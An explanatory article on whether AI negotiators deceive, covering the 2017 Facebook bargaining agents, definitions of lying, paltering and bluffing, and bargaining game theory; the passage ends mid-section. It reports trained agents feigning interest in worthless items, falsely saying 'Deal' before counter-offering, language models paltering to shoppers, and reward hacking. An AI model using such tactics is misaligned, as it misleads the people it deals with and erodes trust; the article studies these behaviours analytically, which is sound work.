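# Hidden strategies in AI negotiators: telling deception from ordinary bargaining

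## Bargaining, private information and the 2017 Facebook agents

An AI negotiator is a computer program that bargains over prices, goods or terms on behalf of a person or organisation, its principal. Its developers can write its tactics by hand or train it, which means letting it negotiate many times and adjusting it towards whatever led to good deals. Training sometimes produces hidden strategies, which are tactics that nobody wrote in and that work better when the other side does not recognise them. Examples include concealing how much the agent would pay, showing interest in goods that are worth nothing to it, and making false claims.

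People who bargain do several of these things too, and many of them think it fair play, so an observer who catches a program doing them cannot immediately conclude that it is deceiving anyone. Deciding whether "deception" is the right word takes some bargaining theory, some understanding of how training works and a close look at particular cases. A well-known early case dates from 2017, when researchers at Facebook trained small negotiating agents and reported that these had "learnt to deceive".

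### A kilogram of rice

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) give the example of a buyer and a seller haggling over a kilogram of white rice. The buyer knows they can buy the same rice on the open market for $2.00, and the seller knows they can sell it there for $1.00. Negotiators call this fallback option a party's best alternative to a negotiated agreement. It determines the party's reservation price, which is the worst price they would accept. The buyer would pay at most $2.00, and the seller would accept no less than $1.00.

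Any price between the two limits leaves both parties better off than the market would. This range is the zone of possible agreement. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, write it as the interval from the seller's reservation price, *s*, to the buyer's, *b*. At a price *p* inside the zone, the buyer gains *b* − *p* and the seller gains *p* − *s*. Whatever the price, the two gains add up to the surplus, *b* − *s*, which is one dollar here. The price determines only how the parties split it. If the buyer could find the same rice elsewhere for 90 cents, *b* would be below *s*, no price would suit both, and the sensible outcome would be no deal.

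The mathematician John Nash proposed that the buyer and seller split the dollar by choosing the price that makes the product of their gains largest. At $1.80 the buyer gains 20 cents and the seller 80, so the product is 0.16. At $1.60 the product is 0.24. It peaks at 0.25 when the price is $1.50, which splits the dollar evenly.

That calculation needs both limits, but in an ordinary negotiation each party knows only its own. A party's reservation price is private information, which its counterpart cannot observe. As Bergemann and colleagues point out, the two parties may not even know whether a zone of agreement exists. Each has to work this out from the offers and messages of a counterpart with a stake in the conclusion.

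Suppose the buyer says that $1.20 is the most they can pay. A seller who believes this will settle for $1.20 or less, and the buyer keeps at least 80 cents of the dollar. The buyer could get part of the same effect without saying anything untrue, by opening low and keeping quiet about the limit. The seller has the same reasons to name a high figure. The temptation to mislead comes from the bargaining situation, so it applies to both people and AI systems. If the buyer refuses to go above $1.20 and the seller refuses to go below $1.70, the talks fail and both lose the dollar they could have shared. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both limits are private, no trading rules can in general guarantee every worthwhile trade if the parties must join willingly, must have reason to answer truthfully and get no money from outside.

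### Training by results

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent as a system that interacts with an environment by means of a policy, a rule that takes the agent's present state and returns an action. For a negotiator, the state consists of its own private values and the conversation so far, the action is the next message or offer, and the environment includes the counterpart. A reward function attaches a number to each step, and the agent's goal is the policy π with the highest expected total:

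$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here *s*₀ is the starting state, *a*ₜ the action at step *t*, and *R* the reward. In a negotiation the reward is usually zero until the last step, when it equals the value of the deal.

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that look for such a policy by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a score, and training makes the actions that preceded a good score more probable. Imitation training instead makes whatever a human did in the same situation more probable, whether or not it turned out well. An agent that learns by trial and error also needs a partner to practise with. One easy option is self-play, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) define in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* as interaction with copies or past versions of oneself.

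Open-ended optimisation is training or search that scores only the outcome, such as the final deal, and leaves the means to the agent. For example, suppose an agent that buys rice is rewarded with the difference between $2.00 and the price it pays. If it pays $1.20, its reward is 80 cents, whether it got that price by being patient or by inventing a rival seller.

Murphy discusses a related problem, reward hacking, in which designers specify the reward badly and the agent maximises it in a way they did not want. The stock example is a machine that turns the world into a paperclip factory because its reward counted only paperclips. A negotiator that misleads its counterpart may or may not be reward hacking. If the principal wanted the lowest price by any means, the reward was specified correctly, and it is the counterpart who has reason to complain.

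### The Facebook experiment

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues applied open-ended optimisation to negotiation in plain English. The five researchers, from Facebook's AI laboratory and the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted a program that could learn to negotiate from dialogues alone, without labels for what each sentence meant. Their networks were tiny compared with current language models, with hidden layers of 64 to 256 units, and the negotiation data was the only English they processed.

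In the task, two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls and have to divide it by chatting. Each player gets a private list of values that adds up to 10 points for the whole pool. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some items are worth something to both, so the players cannot both score 10. When one player marks the chat as finished, each separately enters the division they think they agreed on, and both score zero if the entries conflict. After ten turns they may also give up, in which case both score zero.

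Unlike in the rice example, walking away here is worth nothing to either side, and both know it, so neither has a secret limit. The private information is what each player wants, and how much.

The researchers first collected 5,808 dialogues between workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They paid workers 15 cents a dialogue, with a 5-cent bonus for a maximum score. The workers reached agreement in 80.1% of the dialogues and scored 6.0 points on average.

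Training began with imitation. The network learned to predict the next word, whichever player was speaking, from one player's values and the conversation so far. After this stage it wrote fluent messages but conceded too readily.

Reinforcement learning came next. The agent held 4,086 simulated conversations with a frozen copy of the imitation model. After each one, the procedure compared the agent's score *r* with μ, the running average of earlier scores, and gave every word the agent had produced a credit of roughly

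$$\gamma^{\,T-t}\,(r-\mu), \qquad \gamma = 0.95,$$

where *t* is the word's position and *T* the length of the dialogue. A score above the average made all of the agent's words in that dialogue more probable, and a score below it made them less so. The factor γ favours late words, but not overwhelmingly: a word twenty places before the end still gets about 36% of the credit of the last one. An early demand thus shares in the reward for a good ending, and in any single dialogue it does so whether or not it contributed anything.

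The researchers kept the practice partner frozen because the pair drifted away from human language when both sides learned. To keep the agent using English, they also followed every four reinforcement updates with one on the human dialogues. Newspapers reported the drift as Facebook shutting down bots that had invented a secret language. Kahn (2026) corrects that story in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, explaining that the bots had no incentive to keep to English and fell into an efficient shorthand, and that the researchers changed the set-up because they wanted agents that could negotiate with people.

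The last ingredient, called dialogue rollouts, works while the agent is negotiating. Before each message, the agent drafts 10 candidate turns. It plays each one out to the end of the conversation 5 times, using its own model for both speakers, and averages the scores, giving a deal less weight when the two sides seem likely to record different divisions. Then it sends the candidate with the highest average. Lewis and colleagues saw that this search could select deceptive sentences. Such sentences are improbable under the imitation model, because the workers had mostly been honest, but they may still earn a high reward, and the search ranks candidates by reward.

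The researchers then tested four versions of the agent against the imitation model and against people. Each pair of scores in the table gives the agent's average first and its partner's second, counting failed talks as zero.

| Agent | Points against imitation model | Deals reached | Points against people | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
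| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

The full agent easily beat the imitation agent and nearly always reached a deal with it. Against people, it still outscored its counterparts, by 4.6 points to 4.2, but it reached a deal in only 57.2% of the dialogues, compared with 76.5% for the imitation agent. Counting failed negotiations, it scored slightly lower against people than the imitation agent did (4.6 against 4.7). It outscored the imitation agent only in dialogues that ended in agreement, averaging 8.0 points against 6.2. The version with rollouts but no reinforcement learning scored highest against people, at 5.2.

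Lewis and colleagues attributed the lost deals to hard bargaining. The full agent's dialogues with people averaged 7.2 turns, compared with 5.3 for the imitation agent, and the agents trained or steered by reward tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. The imitation model eventually conceded to this, but people often took zero points rather than give in, which was hard to predict from the simulated partner's behavior. The researchers had told the workers that they were dealing with another person, and few seem to have noticed otherwise.

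This kind of stubbornness is bad for the other side, but it isn't hidden. A counterpart who hears the same demand for the fourth time knows that the negotiator is refusing to give way.

### The worthless books

The claim of deception rests on a different pattern, in which the models at first showed interest in an item worth nothing to them and later conceded it as though making a compromise. Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" of this and print one example.

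The pool held four books, two hats and a ball. The agent would get 5 points for each hat and nothing for the other items. The human would get 1 point for each book, 2 for each hat and 2 for the ball. The agent opened by offering the ball in exchange for everything else. The human refused, saying the ball was worth nothing to them. The agent replied that it needed the hats and that the human could have the rest, and the human accepted. The agent scored 10 out of 10, and the human scored 6 with the four books and the ball.

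This can be read as a feint. The agent's opening proposal claimed four books that were of no use to it, and its next proposal gave them up, which looked generous but lost the agent nothing. Such a move would work on a counterpart who makes the inference described in Facebook's public announcement of the research, that a player who says they want the ball must value it highly. That counterpart would wrongly conclude from the opening proposal that the agent cares about the books.

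Taken literally, though, the agent's messages contain no false statement about its values. The opening message is a conditional offer, which is neither true nor false. In its later message, the agent says it needs the hats, which were worth all of its 10 points. The agent never says that it wants the books for their own sake, or that they are worth anything to it. The human made the only false claim about values in the transcript, calling the ball worthless when it was worth 2 points to them.

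It is also unclear whether the human lost by it. An arbitrator who knew both sides' values and applied Nash's rule, which picks the division with the highest product of the two scores, would have proposed the same deal. That deal gives a product of 10 × 6 = 60. Moving one hat to the human gives 5 × 8 = 40, and moving both leaves the agent with nothing, which makes the product zero. The demand for the books may have kept the human from holding out for a hat, but one transcript is not enough to tell.

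In another printed dialogue, the same version of the agent faced a pool with three balls that were worth nothing to it, and it opened by offering them in return for the hat and the book. It dealt candidly and also scored 10 points out of 10. So the agent did not always claim items it had no use for, but the paper does not report how often it did. It also does not compare the agent with the imitation model, which was never rewarded for points, or with the workers, although their 5,808 dialogues could have been counted.

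The missing comparison would help show where the tactic came from. Facebook says that the researchers did not program it, that the bot discovered it while pursuing its goals, and that people use it regularly. If people do, the training dialogues may well have contained it, and reinforcement learning and rollouts would then have selected a human habit rather than invented a tactic. That would still be a useful result, but a more modest one than "learnt to deceive" suggests.

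*A nasty but effective negotiation strategy* (O'Connor and Carnevale, 1997) studied human negotiations that included an issue on which both parties wanted the same outcome. A negotiator who notices this can pretend to want the opposite, then give way in exchange for something else. Participants misrepresented their interest in this way in 28% of their negotiations, and doing so improved their outcomes. Some misstated their preferences outright, while others kept quiet when their counterpart offered what they already wanted. The task differs from Facebook's, so the 28% can't serve as the human baseline that Facebook's experiment lacks, but it does show that feigning interest was an ordinary human tactic long before Facebook trained its agents.

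Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016) had also designed a similar tactic on purpose. In *The Misrepresentation Game*, their agent, built for the same general kind of multi-issue bargaining, claimed to have exactly the same priorities as the person it faced, so that an offer favouring the agent looked like an even split. People accepted the same offer 88% of the time from the lying agent and 58% of the time from an agent that stated its priorities honestly, and they rated the lying agent's offer as fairer. This was clearly deception, because the agent stated false preferences that its designers had chosen for their effect on the listener. In the Facebook dialogue, the agent stated no false preferences and no designer chose the tactic.

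Lewis and colleagues also report that their full agent would often begin a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then make a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. They class this as a linguistic error, a failure to keep several sentences coherent, but their explanation for it is strategic. In the human dialogues, messages that start with "I agree" tend to come at the end, and the partner seldom goes on bargaining after them. An agent that optimises for reward therefore favours such openings as a way to get its own offer accepted.

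It looks odd to count the false "Deal" as a slip of language and the request for four books as deceit. Saying "Deal" when there is no deal comes much closer to a false statement than asking for the books does, and by the researchers' own account the agent uses the word because of how counterparts respond to it. One difference may be that the request looks clever and the false "Deal" looks clumsy, since the counter-offer exposes it a few words later. But clumsiness is a poor criterion for telling a slip from deceit, because people tell clumsy lies and a sentence can work smoothly by accident.

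The survey *AI Deception* (2023) goes further than the original paper and describes the system's "deceptive plan" to feign interest first so that it could pretend to compromise later. Such a plan would require the agent to anticipate the concession when it made the demand. The idea is not absurd, since rollouts do look ahead to the end of the conversation. But they rank whole messages by average score, so a demand for the books can rank highest without any step that represents what the human will believe about them. Dhruv Batra, one of the five researchers, told Kahn in 2026 that people keep wanting to ascribe intentionality to things that have "perfectly reasonable mechanistic explanations". He was talking about the secret-language panic and a similar one over chatbots on a social network, but his warning also applies to the books. It is a little at odds with the original paper, which he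 co-wrote and which says its agents learnt to deceive.

If a lie requires a statement whose accepted meaning the speaker believes to be false, the agent did not lie about its values when it asked for the books. It may have bluffed, since a bluff requires only an act that misleads the other side to the sender's benefit, but the transcript does not show that the human was misled or that the agent gained by it. Perhaps the agent just opened with a high demand, asking for nearly everything regardless of what each item was worth. Or the demand may have been a stock phrase from the human dialogues that training reinforced because it happened to come before good scores often enough.

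## Lying, misleading, withholding and bluffing

Everyday complaints about dishonesty mix up what a speaker said, what the listener came to believe, what the listener did about it and who gained, though one doesn't always follow from another. In the dialogue about the worthless books, the agent said nothing false about its values but may still have misled the person it was talking to.

The economist Joel Sobel defines each of these separately in *Lying and Deception in Games* (2020). In his model, a sender knows the state θ, a fact that the receiver cannot observe, such as a seller's minimum price. The sender chooses a message *m*, and the receiver hears it and makes a decision.

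### Sobel's definitions

A message is a lie if its accepted meaning rules out the true state. "I can't go below $1.50" means that the seller's minimum is at least $1.50, so a seller whose minimum is $1.00 is lying by saying it. It is a lie regardless of how the buyer reacts or what the seller hoped for.

Many philosophers also say that a lie requires an intention to deceive. Sobel defends leaving this out by citing the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, who wrote eight stories covering every combination of three features: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker means to deceive. Each feature made people more likely to call the statement a lie, but the speaker's belief mattered most.

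Deception depends on what the receiver believes after hearing *m*, compared with what they would have believed after some other message that the sender could have sent. Write μ(θ | *m*) for the probability that the receiver gives to θ after hearing *m*. The message is deceptive if there is another available message *n*, which leaves the truth at least possible, such that

$$\mu(\cdot \mid m) = p\,\mu(\cdot \mid n) + (1-p)\,\rho, \qquad 0 \le p < 1, \quad \rho(\theta) = 0.$$

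The dot stands for every possible state. The formula describes the beliefs after *m* as a blend of the beliefs that *n* would have produced and a belief ρ that rules out the truth. With only two possible states, the formula means that *m* leaves the receiver less confident of the truth than *n* would have.

A message is damaging if another message would have led the receiver to a decision that was better for them, given the true state.

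Suppose the rice seller's minimum is $1.00. The buyer thinks it is either $1.00 or $1.50, and starts out 60% confident that it is $1.00. The buyer values the rice at $2.00 and will make one final offer of either $1.00 or $1.50, which the seller will accept if it meets their minimum. Offering $1.50 guarantees the buyer a gain of $0.50. Offering $1.00 gains the buyer $1.00 if the minimum is $1.00 and nothing if it is $1.50, so it is the better choice whenever the buyer is more than 50% confident that the minimum is $1.00.

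| Seller's message | Buyer's confidence that the minimum is $1.00 | Buyer's offer | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My minimum is $1.00" | 100% | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| No answer | 60% | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| "I turned down $1.40 this morning" | 45% | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| "I can't go below $1.50" | 40% | $1.50 | $0.50 |

Suppose the seller really did turn down $1.40 this morning, but only because they were hoping for more. The remark is then true, but it costs the buyer as much as the lie does, so a seller can deceive without lying. Saying nothing does not harm the buyer here, because the buyer makes the same offer as a fully informed buyer would. Silence is still deceptive by Sobel's definition, because admitting to $1.00 would have given the buyer more accurate beliefs.

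A lie does not always deceive. If every seller overstates their minimum by 50 cents and every buyer knows it, a buyer who hears "$1.50" correctly concludes that the minimum is $1.00, so the lie creates no false belief. Sobel mentions inflated letters of recommendation as another example and notes that people sometimes call this puffery. A lie about a seller's limit also cannot deceive a buyer who ignores everything sellers say about their limits.

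Deception does not always do harm. A doctor may keep the details of a terminal diagnosis from a patient for the patient's own sake. Sobel's later talk, *On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception* (2024), presents a family of definitions of deception and matches each with the preferences for which deceiving someone and harming them coincide. The US Federal Trade Commission counts a practice as deceptive only if its impact on the consumer is material, so its definition is closer to what Sobel calls damage.

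Sobel's introduction describes bluffs as actions or messages that "deceive in order to benefit the Sender". The formal definition is narrower, requiring that the behaviour be deceptive and that the sender would have been better off acting differently if the receiver had known the truth. A large poker bet on a weak hand is a bluff because opponents who could see the cards would call, and the bettor would lose money.

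A false minimum price is not a bluff under Sobel's narrower definition if it is cheap talk, meaning a message that costs nothing to send and binds nobody. A buyer who knew that the minimum was $1.00 would offer $1.00 whatever the seller said, so the seller could not have done better with another message. This result is odd because many negotiators would call a false minimum a bluff. The broader description in Sobel's introduction fits their usage better.

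Sobel defines deception in terms of what the sender thinks the receiver believes, so applying the definition strictly to a program would require knowing whether the program models the receiver's beliefs. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the receiver's actual beliefs, which they can ask the receiver about. The definition of a lie needs a similar adjustment because it depends on what the speaker believes. When researchers have given an agent its private values, they can check its statements against those values.

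### Paltering and withholding

The remark about turning down $1.40 is an example of paltering, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) defines as the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression. In another of the paper's examples, a manager expects no sales growth next year after ten years of growth. When a counterpart asks about next year, the manager replies that sales have grown consistently for ten years.

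Rogers and colleagues contrast paltering with "lying by omission", which in their studies means knowingly leaving a counterpart's mistaken belief uncorrected. Most silence in bargaining is better called withholding, because silence normally has no accepted meaning that could be false, and the counterpart may just be uncertain. Withholding can still harm the counterpart. Rogers and colleagues describe an earlier simulation by Schweitzer and Croson in which people sold a computer with a faulty hard drive. Sellers were far more likely to admit the fault when asked directly, and buyers who did not ask direct questions never learned about it.

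Rogers and colleagues measured the effects of paltering by having 80 students each try to sell a piece of land face to face to a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth $36 million to $44 million for ordinary housing and more than $60 million for commercial development. The buyer's firm had always built housing but now planned a commercial development. The researchers prompted the sellers to ask about the buyer's plans. Some buyers told the truth, and others lied that the plan was residential. The rest paltered, with an answer that began, "We have only ever developed residential property before." Each seller then privately wrote down the lowest price they would accept, knowing that a higher sale price meant a bigger bonus.

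The lowest price sellers would accept averaged $53.6 million after they heard the truth, $46.5 million after a palter and $45.2 million after a lie. Sellers who were misled would accept less because few of them expected a commercial development (8% after a palter and 3% after a lie, compared with 92% after the truth).

The researchers then revealed the buyer's real plan and asked the sellers to rate the buyer's honesty from 1 to 7. Truthful buyers averaged 6.0, palterers 3.0 and liars 2.3. The differences between palterers and liars were not statistically significant, but with fewer than 30 sellers in each group, the study could have been too small to detect a modest difference. Still, the study shows that a true sentence can mislead people about as badly as a false one, and that they resent it when they find out.

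A second negotiation over land used 98 pairs of online participants. The researchers told some buyers to palter about their plans and others to answer honestly. Among pairs that reached a deal, buyers in the paltering group made $1.6 million more. But 15% of the pairs in that group failed to agree, compared with 2% in the honest group. Counting those failures, the two groups' average profits were almost the same, at $10.6 million and $10.5 million. Facebook's full agent had a similar problem with people. It scored well when it reached a deal, but it often failed to reach one.

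The evidence that paltering caused the failures is not strong. Some buyers didn't follow instructions, and when the researchers grouped the pairs by what the buyers actually said, 6 of 48 palterers and 2 of 28 honest buyers failed to reach a deal, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Palterers also rated themselves as more honest than their targets did. In the online negotiation, they rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers they dealt with rated it at 2.8. A fifth of the buyers told to be honest paltered anyway.

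In another experiment, 550 people imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start. One group could tell the truth or palter (mislead with true statements), and the other could tell the truth or lie. In the first group 71% paltered, while in the second 55% lied, even though lying gave an 80% chance of winning a one-dollar bonus and paltering only 60%. In a further study, people imagined having paltered about a car's engine. They rated themselves as less ethical if the buyer had asked directly whether the engine had problems than if the buyer had only said they assumed it did.

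Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course. Of these, 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, and 21% said the same of outright lying. These results need some caution because Harvard investigators later found that one co-author, Francesca Gino, had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who collected the data for the paltering paper, three of the other four authors say Gino helped collect data for the executive survey but not for the other studies, and the fourth does not know.

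Language models also palter. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that praises a fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risks. In the paper's shopping simulations, training assistants on human feedback made paltering more frequent and more harmful to buyers' decisions. The researchers used another language model to label the paltering, and its labels usually matched the majority view of human raters. But the raters often disagreed with one another about whether a passage contained paltering or other forms of what the paper calls bullshit. A palter is harder to recognise than a lie about a known value, because somebody has to judge what impression the words would leave.

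### Definitions that leave intention out

Philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. On this view, a speaker who causes a false belief through an honest error has not deceived anyone, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out. But whether AI systems have intentions is controversial, so some researchers define AI deception by its effects.

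The 2023 survey *AI Deception*, by Park, Goldstein and colleagues, defines deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. "Systematic" excludes occasional accidents. The false beliefs must also come from optimising for something other than truth, such as winning a game or pleasing a user.

Park and colleagues defend this mainly on grounds of risk. A program whose regular behaviour would count as deceptive in a human can mislead people and damage trust, whether or not it has goals in the full sense. They add that even sceptics about machine minds need the distinction. Someone who thinks language models merely play roles can still ask whether a model has learned to play deceptive ones, and the pattern of its outputs will be evidence for or against this.

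A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025), gives a more formal definition. A signaller sends a signal, and a receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

- The receiver's action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain.
- The action is a reasonable response to what the receiver believes.
- The receiver's belief is out of line with the signaller's own belief.

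This approach comes from the study of animal signals, where the sender often can't be said to intend anything. The philosopher Brian Skyrms counts a signal as deceptive if it misleads the receiver and benefits the sender. The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* illustrates the idea with two species of firefly. When a firefly of the first species approaches a patch of forest, the patch has a one-in-three chance of holding a mate and a one-in-six chance of holding a predator. Otherwise it is empty. Mates flash a signal. One day a predator of the second species flashes the same signal, and the approaching firefly, now certain of finding a mate, flies in and is eaten.

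The predator's misleading flash is more than an accident, even if the predator understands nothing. Predators that flash eat better and leave more offspring, so the flashing spreads. The sender's benefit can take the place of intention in the philosophers' definition because it explains why the misleading signal keeps occurring. The same reasoning applies to a trained negotiator, since reinforcement learning can make a misleading phrase common just because it leads to higher reward.

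"Misleads" is hard to define here, even if we leave intention aside. Skyrms counts a signal as misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis object that this definition is too broad, as *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* explains. Suppose a seller's minimum is equally likely to be $1.00, $1.30 or $1.60, and is in fact $1.00. If the seller truthfully rules out $1.60, the probability of $1.30 rises from a third to a half, so the honest hint is misleading under Skyrms's definition.

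A more general objection is that definitions based on effects take in things that few people would call deceit:

- **Camouflage.** A harmless snake with the colouring of a venomous one misleads predators and benefits from it. Biologists happily call this deceptive, but nobody blames the snake. If the word is supposed to carry an accusation, as it does when people use it of a negotiator, the definition has left something out.
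- **Honest mistakes.** A sales agent with an outdated catalogue may tell every customer that a phone has a feature it lacks, and sell more phones as a result. The third condition in the 2025 survey should exclude this, because the customers end up believing what the agent itself "believes". The survey also proposes evidence for separating error from strategy: a false signal should become more likely when it pays more, should recur in similar situations, and should measurably change what receivers believe and do. A mistake that training has reinforced because it pays could pass all of these tests, and the survey would then treat it as deception.
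- **Well-meant simplification.** A tutoring program may teach beginners that electrons circle the nucleus like planets, because this helps them pass a test. It systematically produces a false belief for the sake of something other than the truth, which is all that Park and colleagues require.

A regulator or counterpart often cares more about the false belief an agent creates than about how the agent came to create it. That focus is reasonable for judging how much harm a system does. It is less helpful for judging whether the agent planned to mislead, since a calculated trick and a phrase that spread because it worked can have identical effects.

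The 2025 survey's definition also relies on mental states more than the survey suggests. It avoids intention, but its third condition mentions the signaller's belief. Taken literally, this would exclude the harmless snake, which presumably has no belief about whether it is venomous. The definition would then fail to cover a standard animal signal, despite having its roots in animal signalling. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) openly accepts that deception depends on mental states, arguing that an agent without beliefs cannot really mislead.

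### Five cases

The table applies the definitions to the Facebook agent's opening and to four things that a rice seller whose minimum price is $1.00 might do. The entries for the seller's three statements are based on a buyer who gives the statements some weight, pays more because of them and would have believed the truth. "Bluff" has the broader sense of misleading someone to one's own benefit.

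| Case | Type of message | Deceptive (Sobel) | Damaging | Bluff | Park and colleagues | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening that asks for worthless books | Offer, neither true nor false | If the counterpart infers an interest in the books | If they also concede more | If the agent also gains | If this happens regularly | If they concede more because of it |
| "I can't go below $1.50" | Lie | Yes | Yes | Yes | If habitual | Yes |
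| "I turned down $1.40 this morning" (true) | Palter | Yes | Yes | Yes | If habitual | Yes |
| Silence about the minimum | Withholding | Yes | If disclosure would have lowered the offer | If the seller gains by it | No, if the buyer is merely uncertain | If the buyer pays more because of it |
| "Another buyer has offered me $1.70" (invented) | Lie | Yes | Yes | Yes | If habitual | Yes |

Sobel's definition counts silence as deception, which is its hardest result to accept. Almost everyone who haggles keeps their limit to themselves, so a definition that makes them all deceivers is of little use for telling deception from ordinary bargaining. Silence counts as deceptive because Sobel compares a message with the best alternative the sender had. If the comparison were instead with what the receiver believed beforehand, the silent rice seller would not be deceptive, because the buyer's belief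 stays at 60%. The palter and the lie would still be deceptive, because they lower that belief to 45% and 40%.

Sobel rejects this alternative, partly because a message could then count as deceptive even if the receiver would have believed the same thing whatever the sender said. That objection is fair for the general theory, but the earlier belief seems a more natural starting point in haggling, where buyers do not expect sellers to volunteer their limits.

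The clause about "some outcome other than the truth" excludes almost nothing in bargaining, because every negotiator wants a good deal, including those who never mislead anyone. The requirement that the signaller gain excludes little more, since a seller gains whenever a buyer pays more, for whatever reason. In bargaining, these definitions therefore depend almost entirely on whether the counterpart came to believe something false. Readers can seldom tell that from a transcript, and they could not tell it from the one about the worthless books.

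The false minimum and the invented rival offer have the same entries in every column, yet many negotiators would regard the false minimum as ordinary bargaining and the invented offer as cheating. None of these definitions can explain that difference, because it depends on what buyers and sellers expect of each other and on which statements they are entitled to rely on.

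## Whether a bluff that everyone expects is deception

Negotiators often defend a false minimum price by pointing out that everybody expects one. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* quotes an executive from *Moral Mazes*, a study of corporate managers, who asked: "if everyone knows that we're lying, is a lie really a lie?" Step by step, the defence goes like this:

1. Deceiving people means giving them a false belief.
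2. Rational bargainers know that their counterparts bluff, and they discount what they hear.
3. A bluff that everyone expects therefore gives nobody a false belief.
4. So it is not deception.

The conclusion concerns deception only, since an expected lie is still a lie in Sobel's sense.

Game theory is a good place to test step 3. In an equilibrium, no party gains by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs, and each party correctly anticipates how the others behave. So if anyone discounts properly, parties in equilibrium do. Everybody expects misrepresentation in the two games below, but step 3 holds in only one of them.

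### An auction that fools nobody

The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a simple form of sealed bargaining in 1983. A buyer and a seller trade one item. The buyer's reservation price is *v* and the seller's is *c*. Each is private and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer writes down a bid and the seller an ask. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the midpoint, and otherwise they go home. In one equilibrium they write

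$$\text{bid} = \tfrac{2}{3}v + \tfrac{1}{12}, \qquad \text{ask} = \tfrac{2}{3}c + \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

The buyer's formula is the best response to the seller's, which spreads asks evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. A buyer who raises the bid slightly meets a few more asks and gains *v* minus the bid on each. But the price also rises, by half as much as the bid, in every trade that would have happened anyway. The two effects balance when *v* − bid = ½(bid − ¼), which rearranges to the buyer's formula.

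Suppose *v* is 0.80 and *c* is 0.20. The buyer bids about 0.62, the seller asks about 0.38, and they trade at 0.50. Both have shaded their prices, but neither has hidden anything from a counterpart who knows the formulas. The buyer can recover *c* exactly by multiplying the ask by 3/2 and subtracting 3/8, and the seller can recover *v* from the bid in a similar way.

This works for everyone who has a chance of trading, meaning buyers with *v* above 1/4 and sellers with *c* below 3/4. A buyer who values the item at less than 1/4 can never meet an ask, so their bid does not matter and need not reveal anything.

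Sobel proves that a message cannot be deceptive in an equilibrium where it reveals the sender's information exactly, so the expected bluff is not deceptive here. This is partly because the envelopes are sealed, so each party learns the other's limit too late to use it. A seller who could read the bid first would work out that *v* was 0.80 and ask for 0.80, and buyers would soon stop bidding by that formula.

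Shading can also do harm without fooling anyone. If *v* is 0.60 and *c* is 0.40, the bid is about 0.48 and the ask about 0.52, so the parties don't trade and miss out on a gain of 0.20. They trade only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4.

### Why honesty is hard to design in

A buyer who writes down their true limit while the seller shades gives up a quarter of their expected gain, even though it would seem better if both parties wrote down their true limits. With *v* at 0.80 and *c* at 0.20, the honest buyer pays 0.59 instead of 0.50.

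An organiser could remove the incentive to misreport by charging the buyer *c* and paying the seller *v* whenever *v* is higher. Each party's report then affects whether they trade but not the price that party faces, so neither can gain by misstating it. But the organiser loses *v* − *c* on every trade. The loss averages 1/6 per pair, equal to the whole gain from trade.

By Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, no rule can complete every worthwhile trade without such a loss. A buyer with a high value can always pretend to have a low one, and a seller with a low cost can always pretend to have a high one. A rule has to leave each of them at least as much as they would gain by pretending, and those amounts add up to more than the trade is worth.

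Honesty is possible without a subsidy if the parties give up some trades. For example, a mediator could ask for *v* and *c* and promise to apply the two shading formulas. Neither party would then have a reason to lie, since the mediator already shades by the best amount for them. But the deals would be the same as before, and the mediator would have to block the trade between 0.60 and 0.40 while knowing that both sides wanted it. These deals capture about 84% of the possible gains, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no unsubsidised rule does better when the limits are spread evenly like this.

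Telling negotiators to be truthful does not solve the problem, because they also need rules that protect them from the consequences of telling the truth, and ordinary haggling has no such rules.

### A bet that misleads a caller who expects it

The other game is a single round of poker betting. The pot holds 1 unit. Half the time the bettor has a strong hand, which wins if the players show their cards, and half the time a weak one, which loses. The bettor sees the hand and either bets 1 unit or checks, which means showing the cards without betting. The opponent can call a bet by matching it, or fold and give up the pot.

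A caller risks 1 unit to win 2, so calling breaks even when a third of bets are bluffs. In equilibrium the bettor bets every strong hand and half the weak ones, which keeps the bluffs at exactly a third. The caller calls half the time. Out of 100 hands, the results look like this:

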